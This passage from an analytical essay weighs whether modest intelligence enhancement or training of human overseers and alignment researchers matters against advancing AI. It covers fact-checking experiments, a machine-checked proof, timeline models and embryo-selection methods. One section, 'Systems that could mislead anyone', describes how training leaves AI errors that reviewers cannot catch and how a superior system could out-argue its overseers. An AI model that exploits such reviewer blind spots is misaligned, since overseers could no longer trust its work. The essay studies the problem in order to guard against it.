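The best evidence on training overseers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, and let them search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time in the first round. In a later round, after the same pool of people had practised the task, unaided raters were right 82.7 percent of the time.

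The Elo formula gives a way to compare this with enhancement, if one treats each sentence as an opponent of fixed strength. A rater who is right 75.1 percent of the time has odds of about 3 to 1. At 82.7 percent the odds are about 4.8 to 1, and the increase is worth:

400 × log₁₀(4.78 / 3.02) ≈ 80 points

The next table compares this with a gain of about 35 points, the top of the likely range for stimulants in chess. The accuracies for the 35-point and 50-point gains are calculations, and the others are Jain and colleagues' results.

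| Who checks the sentence | Accuracy | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| One unpractised rater | 75.1% | 0 |
| One unpractised rater with a 35-point gain | 78.7% | 35 |
| One unpractised rater with a 50-point gain | 80.1% | 50 |
| A majority vote of five or six unpractised raters | 80.6% | 56 |
| One practised rater | 82.7% | 80 |

Practice seems to have helped more than twice as much as the drugs would at the top of that range. Even taking the majority answer from several people helped slightly more than a 50-point gain for one rater. The comparison is rough because nobody randomly assigned raters to practise, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out, and nobody has tested the drugs on fact-checking. Still, a few hours of practice at the job itself looks more promising than a general boost in ability.

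Jain and colleagues also gave raters help from an AI fact-checker that was 87.7 percent accurate on its own. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate than it was. Showing them only the web pages and quotations it had found raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Adding its reasoning and verdict gave no reliable improvement, because people tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

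Once raters had practised, the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. Better overseers therefore need different help, and an organisation that trained its staff without changing their tools could lose part of the benefit of the training.

### A proof that nobody had to read

In some cases an overseer's ability hardly matters because a program can do the checking. For example, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

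Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to reach the end, and someone 20 percent faster would need about 490. Neither reader would be much use for checking the argument, because nobody can hold one that long in their head.

Programs checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct because dozens of people compiled the code without errors and several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages. A mathematician at the University of Waterloo reports running similar checks on the university's computers (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A second, independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found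 no errors.

People still had to confirm that the program had checked the right statement, because a flawless proof of a slightly different one would pass every mechanical test. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in number theory had examined it carefully. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Rubinstein also published the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they mean what mathematicians take them to mean. Checking the meaning required expertise, but the experts had to understand a short statement rather than 17 million lines.

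Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but understanding why the hypothesis is true is much harder, and none of them can explain the proof yet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

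For this kind of work, the gap in ability between people and AI could grow enormously without making checking less reliable. Modest enhancement would barely improve it, though it might help people understand the result sooner.

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the goal of alignment research has no statement that a program could check, because nobody has written down in that form what it would mean for an AI system to pursue what people intend. Overseers of that research have to judge whether a test measures the right thing or whether an argument is convincing. METR found that models are still worse than people at some of this. If AI is closest to human level at these judgments, the table of success rates implies that a slightly abler overseer would help most there.

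### Too much to check

Overseers can apply good judgement only to what they look at. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, produce plans, code and messages much faster than anyone can read them. If an overseer has time to examine 5 percent of this output properly, one who works 20 percent faster can examine 6 percent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users tend to keep granting an agent's repeated requests for permission until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code must be correct if it passes its tests.

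Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from complacency when they monitor automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts and novices alike become complacent, and that this is more likely when the system is very reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same worry about people who audit AI, since almost everything they see will be fine.

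Inattention can make an overseer miss many errors they are able to catch. Suppose an overseer would catch half of a system's serious errors if they looked at each one properly, but is so tired or bored that they look properly at only 60 percent (an invented figure). They would then catch 30 percent. Adding 50 points to their rating would raise that to about 34 percent, whereas restoring their full attention would raise it to 50 percent. If the overseer has missed a night's sleep, a stimulant might restore some of their attention, but sleep would too.

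Overseers can also lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on critical thinking and expertise, and that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to oversee it. They don't estimate how large the loss is, and some of the research they rely on is preliminary. But even a moderate loss could cancel a gain of a few IQ points, and it would affect everyone who uses these tools.

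Mitchell and colleagues propose mostly organisational remedies. Employers could rotate staff before their attention fails, teach them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep doing some of the work themselves. Developers could build in pauses at important decisions. These proposals are based on research into older kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them as a package on people who oversee AI agents. Even so, the proposals address causes of failure that extra intelligence wouldn't remove.

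One advantage of general ability over training is that training needs examples with known answers. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, and an employer could plant known errors in an agent's work to see who catches them. But nobody can provide a known answer for a new argument about whether a superhuman system is safe. An overseer judging something unlike anything in their training must rely more on general ability, so a small gain might help more there than it did for the fact-checkers, though none of the experiments tested this.

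### Systems that could mislead anyone

All of this assumes the overseer has some chance. A system far enough ahead could presumably produce an argument no human could see through, and then it wouldn't matter whether the overseer had an IQ of 130 or 137.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this could happen even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. When developers train a system to produce research reviewers approve of, they remove the mistakes reviewers notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make errors that don't resemble human ones, or support a correct conclusion with an argument that nobody can evaluate.

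This is a problem for the Elo table too, because the system adapts to its overseers. If reviewers become slightly abler, training removes slightly more mistakes, but the remaining ones are again those the reviewers miss. The new reviewers would still be better at catching errors than the old ones, but by less than a test on ordinary errors would suggest.

Weaknesses that all humans share also limit what a larger team can do. At a gap of 400, one overseer has a 9 percent chance of success. If ten overseers worked independently and a single warning were enough, at least one would succeed 61 percent of the time, or 71 percent if each had gained 50 points. But if overseers miss the system's remaining errors because of a shared weakness, the ten will mostly fail together, and adding people or IQ points won't help much.

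Unaided human oversight will probably fail once AI is far enough ahead, with or without modest enhancement, but it can still be useful before then. How long it stays useful depends on how fast the gap grows. If AI gained on its overseers at the old pace of chess programs, about 45 rating points a year, it would take almost nine years to go from parity to a lead of 400. At AlphaGo's pace in 2017, it would take less than six months. Nobody knows which pace is closer to AI's progress in judging research or arguments, and that progress may not be steady.

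Mistakes made during that period can also have effects after it ends. Developers use people's ratings to train AI models, so a rater who approves a persuasive falsehood helps train the next model to produce more like it. Catching 57 percent of such errors instead of 50 percent would improve the models that later overseers have to deal with, even if those models eventually become too capable for anyone to check. Only people who are already adults are likely to be in a position to do this work, and the best-supported ways for them to catch more errors are practice, rest and a second opinion.

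## Whether abler researchers could help before AI surpasses them

Alignment researchers, unlike overseers, don't have to keep up with the AI they are trying to make safe. If someone works out how to build an AI that reliably does what people intend, the method stays correct even when later models are far cleverer than its inventor. So the third premise of the all-or-nothing argument, that enhancement helps only so far as it closes the gap between people and AI, looks false for alignment research. Researchers need good ideas before anyone builds an AI too capable to correct. Modest enhancement could still fail to help, because the abler people might arrive too late or might mostly work on building AI instead.

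### What a small shift does to the top

If alignment is short of exceptional thinkers, as advocates of enhancement believe, the number of people at the top matters more than the average, and a small change in the average changes that number a lot. An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.135 percent of people on the bell curve are above it. Suppose every child gained 7 points, roughly what a couple could expect from choosing the best of ten embryos. The mean would be 107, so 145 would be closer to it:

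(145 − 107) / 15 = 2.53 standard deviations

About 0.565 percent of people would be above that level, which is 4.2 times as many. The multiple is larger for higher cut-offs.

| IQ above | People per million now | If everyone gains 7 points | Increase if only 2% of children gain 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,750 | 62,600 | 3.5% |
| 145 | 1,350 | 5,650 | 6.4% |
| 160 | 32 | 205 | 11% |

The last column is much closer than the others to what could happen soon, but it still assumes that couples gain the full 7 points. A couple with five embryos, some failed transfers and an interest in their child's health might expect 2.2 points. With that gain, selecting 2 percent of births would increase the number of people above 145 by about 1 percent.

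It also matters who the 2 percent are. If their children would have averaged 110 without selection, because the parents are abler than most, the full gain would raise the number above 145 by something like 25 to 30 percent. (The scores may work less well for well-off families, which would reduce this.)

None of this helps much if alignment needs people 7 standard deviations above the mean. Among eight billion people, the bell curve predicts 0.01 such people now and 0.26 if everyone gained 7 points, so a modest gain wouldn't produce many of them.

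### Whether ability still matters among the very able

Having more people with IQs above 145 is useful only if they achieve more than people with IQs of 135. Some psychologists have thought that extra intelligence above a certain level does not contribute to creative work, an idea known as the threshold hypothesis.

The best evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented young people. Most of them took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at about 12 or 13. An exam meant for much older students can distinguish between children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

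*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tracked 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1 percent, for more than 25 years. The higher their maths score by age 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or scientific publication as adults. This was true within each group whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so it wasn't just that abler children spent longer at university.

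Other reviews agree. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, conclude that the top 1 percent contains over a third of the range of ability, that differences within it have real consequences, and that there is no threshold beyond which greater ability stops mattering. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little consistent evidence for such a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and the reported thresholds differed.

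But these results are correlations. A 13-year-old with a very high maths score may also have a good school, pushy parents or an obsession with maths, and embryo selection wouldn't provide any of these. Wai and Brown describe research in which talented children with more opportunities to study science and maths before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after researchers partly adjusted for ability. People who became leaders in science and technology also worked longer hours than those who didn't.

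The expected effect on any one person is tiny. In a meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite, cognitive test scores correlated at 0.19 with creative achievement in science. Seven IQ points are 0.47 standard deviations, so even if the whole correlation were causal, they would raise expected achievement by only 0.47 × 0.19 = 0.09 standard deviations. The true figure is probably higher, because most of those studies asked people to rate their own achievements and the meta-analysis left out gifted samples. Even so, modest enhancement would have to help by slightly improving the odds for many people.

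Inferring from patents to alignment research is also a big jump, because an inventor can usually find out whether an invention works, while an alignment researcher often can't. The precocious-youth study makes it less plausible that small gains in ability are worthless among people who are already very able. It can't show whether alignment is too hard for everyone now alive, because nobody above the human range took part.

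### The twenty-year wait

A child whose parents choose an embryo this month would turn 20 in 2047. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an enhancement advocate who writes as tsvibt, accepts that this delay is a serious problem. In his 2026 essay *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, he grants that engineering embryos is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means something that would probably take over the world soon after someone built it.

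Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unjustified to put the probability of superhuman AI within the next 15 years above 80 percent. He argues that today's models got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out and written down, and that they are still poor at forming new concepts. A commenter on the essay objects that training models on new tasks can also give them skills that nobody has demonstrated to them. Benson-Tilsen's case is stronger for the kinds of research where METR found models still behind people, such as designing useful tests.

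Benson-Tilsen would switch to enhancing adults if that were faster. But nobody knows what change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent, so researchers would have to test one change after another, and each test might take a year. Geneticists, by contrast, can learn which variants are associated with high intelligence by studying people who are already alive. He expects adult methods to take decades too, unless there is an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

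### A rescue in year 40 or year 50

Suppose enhanced people will eventually end the danger from AGI, by solving alignment or in some other way. If they manage it in year 40 instead of year 50, they make a difference in exactly those cases where AGI would have arrived in between. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Then:

reduction in risk = (1 − p)^40 − (1 − p)^50

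Benson-Tilsen calculates that bringing the rescue forward by ten years removes about 5 percentage points of risk if p is 5 percent (0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052) and about 1 point if p is 10 percent. The table adds some other values.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of AGI within 15 years | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Risk removed by a rescue in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 45% | 8.2 points |
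| 5% | 54% | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 79% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 96% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| 30% | 99.5% | 0.00006% | 0.00006 points |

At 30 percent a year, the benefit is less than one in a million. But at 10 percent a year, which is about as confident as Benson-Tilsen thinks anyone should be, the risk of extinction still falls by one percentage point, which would be an enormous benefit.

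His earlier essay *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) has a more detailed model. In the model, enhanced people contribute nothing for the first 20 years after a method of enhancement is developed. They then complete ten stages of research in sequence, averaging two years each. With a 5 percent yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 reduces it by 1.8. With a 3 percent yearly chance, the second reduction is 3.1 points.

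Both calculations assume that AGI is certain to be fatal unless the rescue comes first, and that the rescue is certain to work. Benson-Tilsen says readers should scale the results down if they disagree. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of turning out well without the rescue, and that enhanced people have an even chance of succeeding, would divide 5.2 points by four to get 1.3.

A more important limit is that he calculates the value of large gains in intelligence, and a gain of 7 IQ points is unlikely to bring the rescue ten years sooner. Suppose the rescue in year 40 takes 20 years of research, and modest selection of 2 percent of births makes that research 6.4 percent faster, in line with the increase in people with IQs above 145. (This is generous, because most researchers would be too old to have been selected as embryos.) The research would then take 18.8 years. Finishing 1.2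 years earlier lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points if p is 5 percent and 0.2 if it is 10 percent, before any of the discounts. Even these small reductions depend on several favourable assumptions.

### What current forecasts imply

The calculation is extremely sensitive to p, and forecasts of AGI differ too much to settle its value. In November 2026 Mowshowitz quoted an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Automating AI research isn't the same as reaching AGI, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. But an even chance of AGI within two years would mean a p of about 29 percent.

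One longer forecast comes from a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's January 2026 essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might backfire. The commenter predicted AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years later. If there is an even chance of AGI within 12 or 13 years, the middle of the first range, p is a little over 5 percent.

Someone who thinks AGI is probably close shouldn't simply read off the bottom row, though. A constant p of 30 percent means being 99.5 percent sure that AGI will come within 15 years, and hardly anyone should be that sure. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to a fast world, where p is 30 percent, and a 20 percent chance to a slow one, where current methods run into an obstacle and p is 2 percent. The benefit of the earlier rescue is then:

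0.8 × 0.00006 + 0.2 × 8.2 ≈ 1.6 points

Nearly all of the expected benefit comes from the case where AGI arrives late, so uncertainty about timelines favours slow methods even for people who expect AGI soon. I think this part of Benson-Tilsen's argument is right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the general point that one should weigh each timeline by both its likelihood and how much one could achieve if it were true.

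But if AI does develop slowly, other efforts that take decades will also have time to work. Universities could train many more alignment researchers in 40 years, and doubling their number would do far more than a 6 percent increase in people with IQs above 145. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement is neglected, and asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up enhancement. That is a good reason for a few more people to work on speeding up enhancement, provided the method is strong enough to matter.

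### Stopping AI while people become more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop AI development rather than rely on it being slow, and they see enhancing human intelligence as one of the most promising uses of the time gained. They argue on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that alignment is probably solvable but far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical attempt. Smarter people might be better at noticing their own blind spots.

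The site's argument for enhancing humans rather than using smarter machines is that humans come "pre-aligned". They share basic motives, other people can usually follow their reasoning, and we have at least some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. People enhanced far beyond the human range might be harder to read, which is a problem for the radical version of the plan. The site acknowledges that success is not guaranteed.

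A pause makes slow methods more valuable by lowering the yearly chance of AGI, but only if the pause lasts. For example, an international agreement might cut that chance from 30 percent to 2 percent, but the chance would return to 30 percent as soon as the agreement collapsed.

| Length of the pause | Chance of no AGI by year 40 |
|---|---|
| No pause | 0.00006% |
| 10 years | 0.002% |
| 20 years | 0.05% |
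| 30 years | 1.5% |
| 40 years | 45% |

A ten-year pause would greatly help people already doing alignment research, but it would barely help a plan that needs 40 years. A 20-year pause would end just as the first selected children were old enough to start work.

Benson-Tilsen argues that if nobody is working on a permanent solution, a pause is like bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. Finishing the solution a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

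He also expects some AI research to continue during any pause. Regulators can find huge training runs because the runs need data centres, chips and a lot of electricity. As he explains in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, theoretical research needs only ordinary computers and conversation, so it would be much harder to stop. If theorists kept finding better methods during the pause, a yearly chance of 2 percent would be too optimistic by the end.

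Not everyone thinks a long delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Considering only what is good for particular people, he finds that the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A brief pause would be too short for children not yet born to grow up and help as researchers. People who give later generations more weight than Bostrom does in this analysis would accept a longer pause.

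The advocates of pausing AI and enhancing humans also want far larger gains than companies now sell. The hope in *If Anyone Builds It* is for people one or two steps beyond Einstein. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes strong amplification as a gain of perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius or a genius a world-class one.

Even that falls short of his target of 7 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. tsvibt estimates that existing polygenic scores, combined with reproductive technology that doesn't exist yet, could add about 50 points. A child would then need an expected IQ of 155 without enhancement to reach 205 with it. A gain of 7 points is less than a quarter of the smallest of these figures, so accepting the case for a pause doesn't require believing that today's embryo selection is an important part of it.

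### Abler people would also build AI faster

Enhancement that enables more people to do alignment research would also enable more people to make AI more powerful, and AI companies pay very well. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists many ways enhancement could go wrong. Benson-Tilsen wrote it to challenge his own position and rejects many of the items, but says some give him pause.

Suppose first that enhancement speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor. Whichever would have finished first still finishes first, only sooner. This could do harm, because laws and treaties depend on politicians negotiating and the public understanding the danger, and both take time. Most of the people involved would be too old to have had the enhancement, so they would be no better at acting in the shorter time available.

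Adding people might also speed up AI development more than alignment research. AI developers can try many ideas at once, quickly see which ones work and combine them. In alignment, according to the list, the most important problems mostly won't appear until someone builds AGI, and a newcomer has to understand many known constraints before knowing where to look.

According to the list, alignment benefits mostly from more extremely clever people, whereas AI development also benefits from more somewhat clever ones. This is the list's most awkward item for modest enhancement, because it seems to suggest that a small gain would do more harm than good. The objection is partly offset because a general gain would increase the number of extremely clever people by a larger factor. If everyone gained 7 IQ points, there would be 2.8 times as many people above 130 and 6.5 times as many above 160. That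 would favour alignment if people kept choosing their fields as they do now.

That answer fails if solving alignment takes people far more able than anyone now alive. A modest gain would then give AI companies many more good engineers but produce nobody who could solve alignment. Modest enhancement would then be worse than none, which is a stronger conclusion than that of the all-or-nothing argument.

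The precocious-youth study can't show which of these is right, because it counted patents and scientific papers, and the people who are good at producing those are the same people who could speed up AI.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest reply uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to catch people who prefer things as they are for no good reason. If someone says that raising a quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, they should explain why the present level happens to be best.

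When tsvibt applies the argument to AI, he says that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk, though he says this isn't really a proof.

I don't think the argument works, because it's quite plausible that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI. If nobody had an IQ above 100, nobody would be close to building AGI. Someone can believe that without wanting to lower anyone's intelligence, since lower intelligence would also mean worse medicine, less science and more poverty. The reversal test is a good way to question whether enhancement would be bad overall, but the claim here is only that it would increase one risk.

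There may also be a dangerous middle range of intelligence, in which people are clever enough to build AGI but not to align it. If humanity is in that range now, it would be safer at a lower level, where nobody could build AGI, or at a much higher one, where somebody could align it. A small increase could be a mistake even though the present level isn't the safest, because it might only bring the danger sooner.

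*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests another answer to the test. Governments and professions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in people could weaken whatever ability these institutions have to control dangerous technology. This is a much stronger reason to worry about sudden large gains than about a gain of a few points in a small share of births.

Benson-Tilsen's other replies don't depend on the reversal test. He argues that good outcomes are narrower targets than bad ones, just as operating on someone takes far more knowledge than injuring them, and that extra brainpower should therefore do more for the people trying to get AI right. But needing more knowledge doesn't mean that each bit of extra ability produces more progress. It could equally mean that alignment researchers are further from finishing, and that a small increase in speed gets AI developers to their goal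 first.

He also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger more clearly and to stop. He thinks the people building AGI would find it harder to continue if many people who were obviously abler than today's researchers all said it must not be built. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. Many have surely never looked at the question closely, but AI researchers have, and plenty of very able ones continue their work. A gain of 7 IQ points wouldn't create a group so much abler than these researchers that they would feel obliged to listen.

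When critics say that society steers clever people into building AI, tsvibt answers that this is itself a hard problem and that solving it will take more brainpower. That may be true, but the abler people would have to fix society's incentives before those incentives drew them into building AI too.

It isn't clear whether a small gain in everyone's intelligence would make AI more or less dangerous. Much of this uncertainty comes from an assumption in Benson-Tilsen's list that enhancement would be available to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and impractical. But an organisation can train its alignment researchers to judge evidence better without also training a rival's engineers, and the benefits of training start in weeks rather than decades.

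### When AI does the research

AI now does a lot of the research at AI companies, which could make extra human researchers either less valuable or more. Anthropic's employees estimate a 12-fold speed-up from AI. If that means AI does 11 units of work for every unit a person does, and AI and human work are interchangeable, a 6 percent increase in human researchers adds only about 0.5 percent to the total.

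Human and AI work aren't fully interchangeable yet, though. Imagine a project that takes one researcher ten weeks, with eight weeks of programming and experiments and two weeks of deciding what to test and what the results mean. AI makes the first part 12 times faster but doesn't help with the second:

8/12 + 2 ≈ 2.7 weeks

A researcher who decides 10 percent faster saves about 0.18 weeks in either case, which is less than 2 percent of the original project but almost 7 percent of the shorter one. As long as AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it, a small improvement in human judgement matters more than it used to.

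This argument favours people who already know the field. Benson-Tilsen expects the most important research to speed up only a little, because coding never held it back. If he is right, human judgement could stay valuable for a long time. But once AI can also decide what to test and interpret the results, a person who does this work 10 percent faster saves no time. In the extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, AI could be close to doing all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, twenty years before a child selected as an embryo today turns 20.

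## Whether the only real choice is radical enhancement or none

According to the all-or-nothing argument, only radical enhancement could matter against superhuman AI. That conclusion leaves a choice between radical enhancement and none only if radical enhancement would succeed where moderate enhancement fails and there is no other way to respond.

The first claim is hard to judge because nobody can radically enhance anyone yet. Most proposals start with an embryo's genes, and the rest would change an adult's brain or copy it into a computer.

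### Selecting embryos over many rounds

Selecting harder within one generation produces only a limited gain. In the comments on *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimates that choosing the best of 10,000 sperm and then the best of ten embryos would add about 13 IQ points. The procedure could cost several hundred thousand dollars, and nobody has a practical way to read a sperm's DNA without destroying the sperm.

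Iterated embryo selection would escape this limit by breeding the embryos with each other. A laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos from several couples, turn cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, and use them to make a new batch, then repeat the process with the best of that batch. Each round combines favourable variants from more ancestors, as crop breeding does, but nobody has to wait for the embryos to grow up. According to *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls this "in vitro eugenics" because scientists could breed several human generations in the laboratory.

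In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought eggs and sperm derived from stem cells could make the effects very large. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the possible gain at several standard deviations.

The largest figures rely on polygenic scores far outside the range where anyone has tested them. By Herasight's estimate, ability rises by 0.448 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. To raise ability by 7 standard deviations, a laboratory would have to raise the score by:

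7 / 0.448 ≈ 15.6 standard deviations

Among 500,000 people, the highest score should be a little under 5 standard deviations above the average. The laboratory would have to rely on the score at about three times that distance from the average. *Superbabies*, a 2024 essay on these technologies, compares this to height. It is probably impossible to produce a healthy person who is ten feet tall, however high one pushes a score for height.

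The gains from enhancement could still be huge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that some human genomes have already produced the greatest geniuses in history, so at least that level is possible, and that millions of such people would transform science. By Agar's definition, even this would be moderate enhancement.

### What is missing from the genetic methods

Iterated selection needs human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from the skin cells of mice, and the resulting pups grew up healthy and fertile. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the company turned human blood cells into stem cells, and those into miniature ovaries containing immature eggs. The company has not yet grown the eggs to maturity.

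Making human sperm from stem cells is at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got human and macaque stem cells to develop into early sperm cells inside live mice, but the cells didn't fully mature, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Some companies are already commercialising lab-grown sperm before the science is ready, judging by the title of Delange (2026), *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, which discusses the remaining scientific and safety problems.

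A team in Oregon made eggs from skin cells without turning them into stem cells first. In Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*, Hayashi calls this technique too inefficient and risky for clinics to use now. The team expects to need at least another decade to refine it, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*.

Once the eggs and sperm work, selection might be fairly quick. If each round took six months and added the 7 points that a couple can expect from ten embryos, seven rounds would add about 50 points in three and a half years. A biologist who writes as Metacelsus has proposed a faster method that skips the embryos. It would put cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's DNA and halves it to make eggs and sperm, then select the best results, fuse them, and repeat. So far he has got cells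 about three-quarters of the way through one meiosis.

Both methods also have to reproduce imprinting, the pattern in which some genes work only in the copy from the mother and others only in the copy from the father. Errors in this pattern cause serious developmental disorders, and when *Superbabies* came out, nobody could reproduce it in the laboratory. *Superbabies* recommends testing the whole procedure on a large mammal such as a monkey and watching the babies for a year or more, since subtle damage might not show at birth. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* proposes a new primate research centre for this.

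Editing the genes directly would avoid all the breeding, but each variant has only a tiny effect, so a large gain in intelligence would take hundreds or thousands of changes. None of the 37 approved gene and cell therapies that *Superbabies* lists targets more than one gene. Every known editing method also sometimes changes the wrong piece of DNA. If each edit had one chance in a thousand of causing serious harm (an invented figure), an embryo with a thousand edits would have a 63 percent chance of serious harm.

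Many parents may not want any of this. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 percent of people approved of genetic testing to select embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that approval of IVF was about as low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose dramatically afterwards.

### Changing the brain of an adult

A method that worked on adults could help much sooner. Elon Musk, who wants people to merge with AI so that it doesn't make them obsolete, hopes that brain-computer interfaces will eventually produce "superhuman intelligence". These devices read brain signals through implanted electrodes or a headset. Erler and Müller (2025) explain in *AI as IA* that developers design them mainly for patients. People with paralysis have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs and artificial limbs.

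Moving a cursor by thought is a great help to someone who can't move their hands, but it doesn't make them better at intellectual work such as physics. The devices Erler and Müller describe for healthy people are much less ambitious. Some Chinese schools tried headbands meant to show teachers how well pupils were paying attention, but critics doubted their accuracy. Interfaces that also stimulate the brain are still experimental, and implants can cause infection, bleeding and brain damage. Nobody has shown how an interface would raise general intelligence, so there is no sensible estimate of the gain.

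The same problem is worse when editing an adult's genes. An embryo begins as one cell, and the cells that descend from it inherit any change, but an adult's brain has billions of cells behind a barrier that keeps most large molecules out. Many of the relevant variants may also have already had their effect while the brain was growing.

Brain emulation would leave biology behind. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy would start out no cleverer than the original, but it could run faster, and a brilliant researcher could be copied a thousand times. In 2024 the FlyWire group published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the brain learns.

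Emulation may also arrive too late to be useful. Millidge argues that if neuroscientists understood the brain's algorithms well enough to emulate it, developers could build AGI by programming those algorithms directly.

| Method | Gain that advocates hope for | Progress so far | Main missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated embryo selection | Several SDs | Immature human eggs from stem cells | Mature eggs and sperm, correct imprinting, tests in monkeys |
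| Many edits in one embryo | Perhaps 50 IQ points with existing scores | Approved therapies that target one gene | Hundreds or thousands of accurate edits |
| Brain-computer interface | "Superhuman intelligence" | Control of devices by thought | Any known way to raise general intelligence |
| Brain emulation | Greater speed and many copies | Wiring diagram of a fly's brain | A detailed human scan and a working model of its cells |

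### Why timing counts against radical enhancement too

Advocates of the all-or-nothing view often dismiss ordinary embryo selection because the children will take 20 years to grow up. Radically enhanced children would take just as long, and nobody can make them yet. Millidge guesses that the technology for making them at scale is 15 to 30 years away. The first of them would then turn 20 between 2061 and 2076, while a child from an embryo chosen now would turn 20 in 2047.

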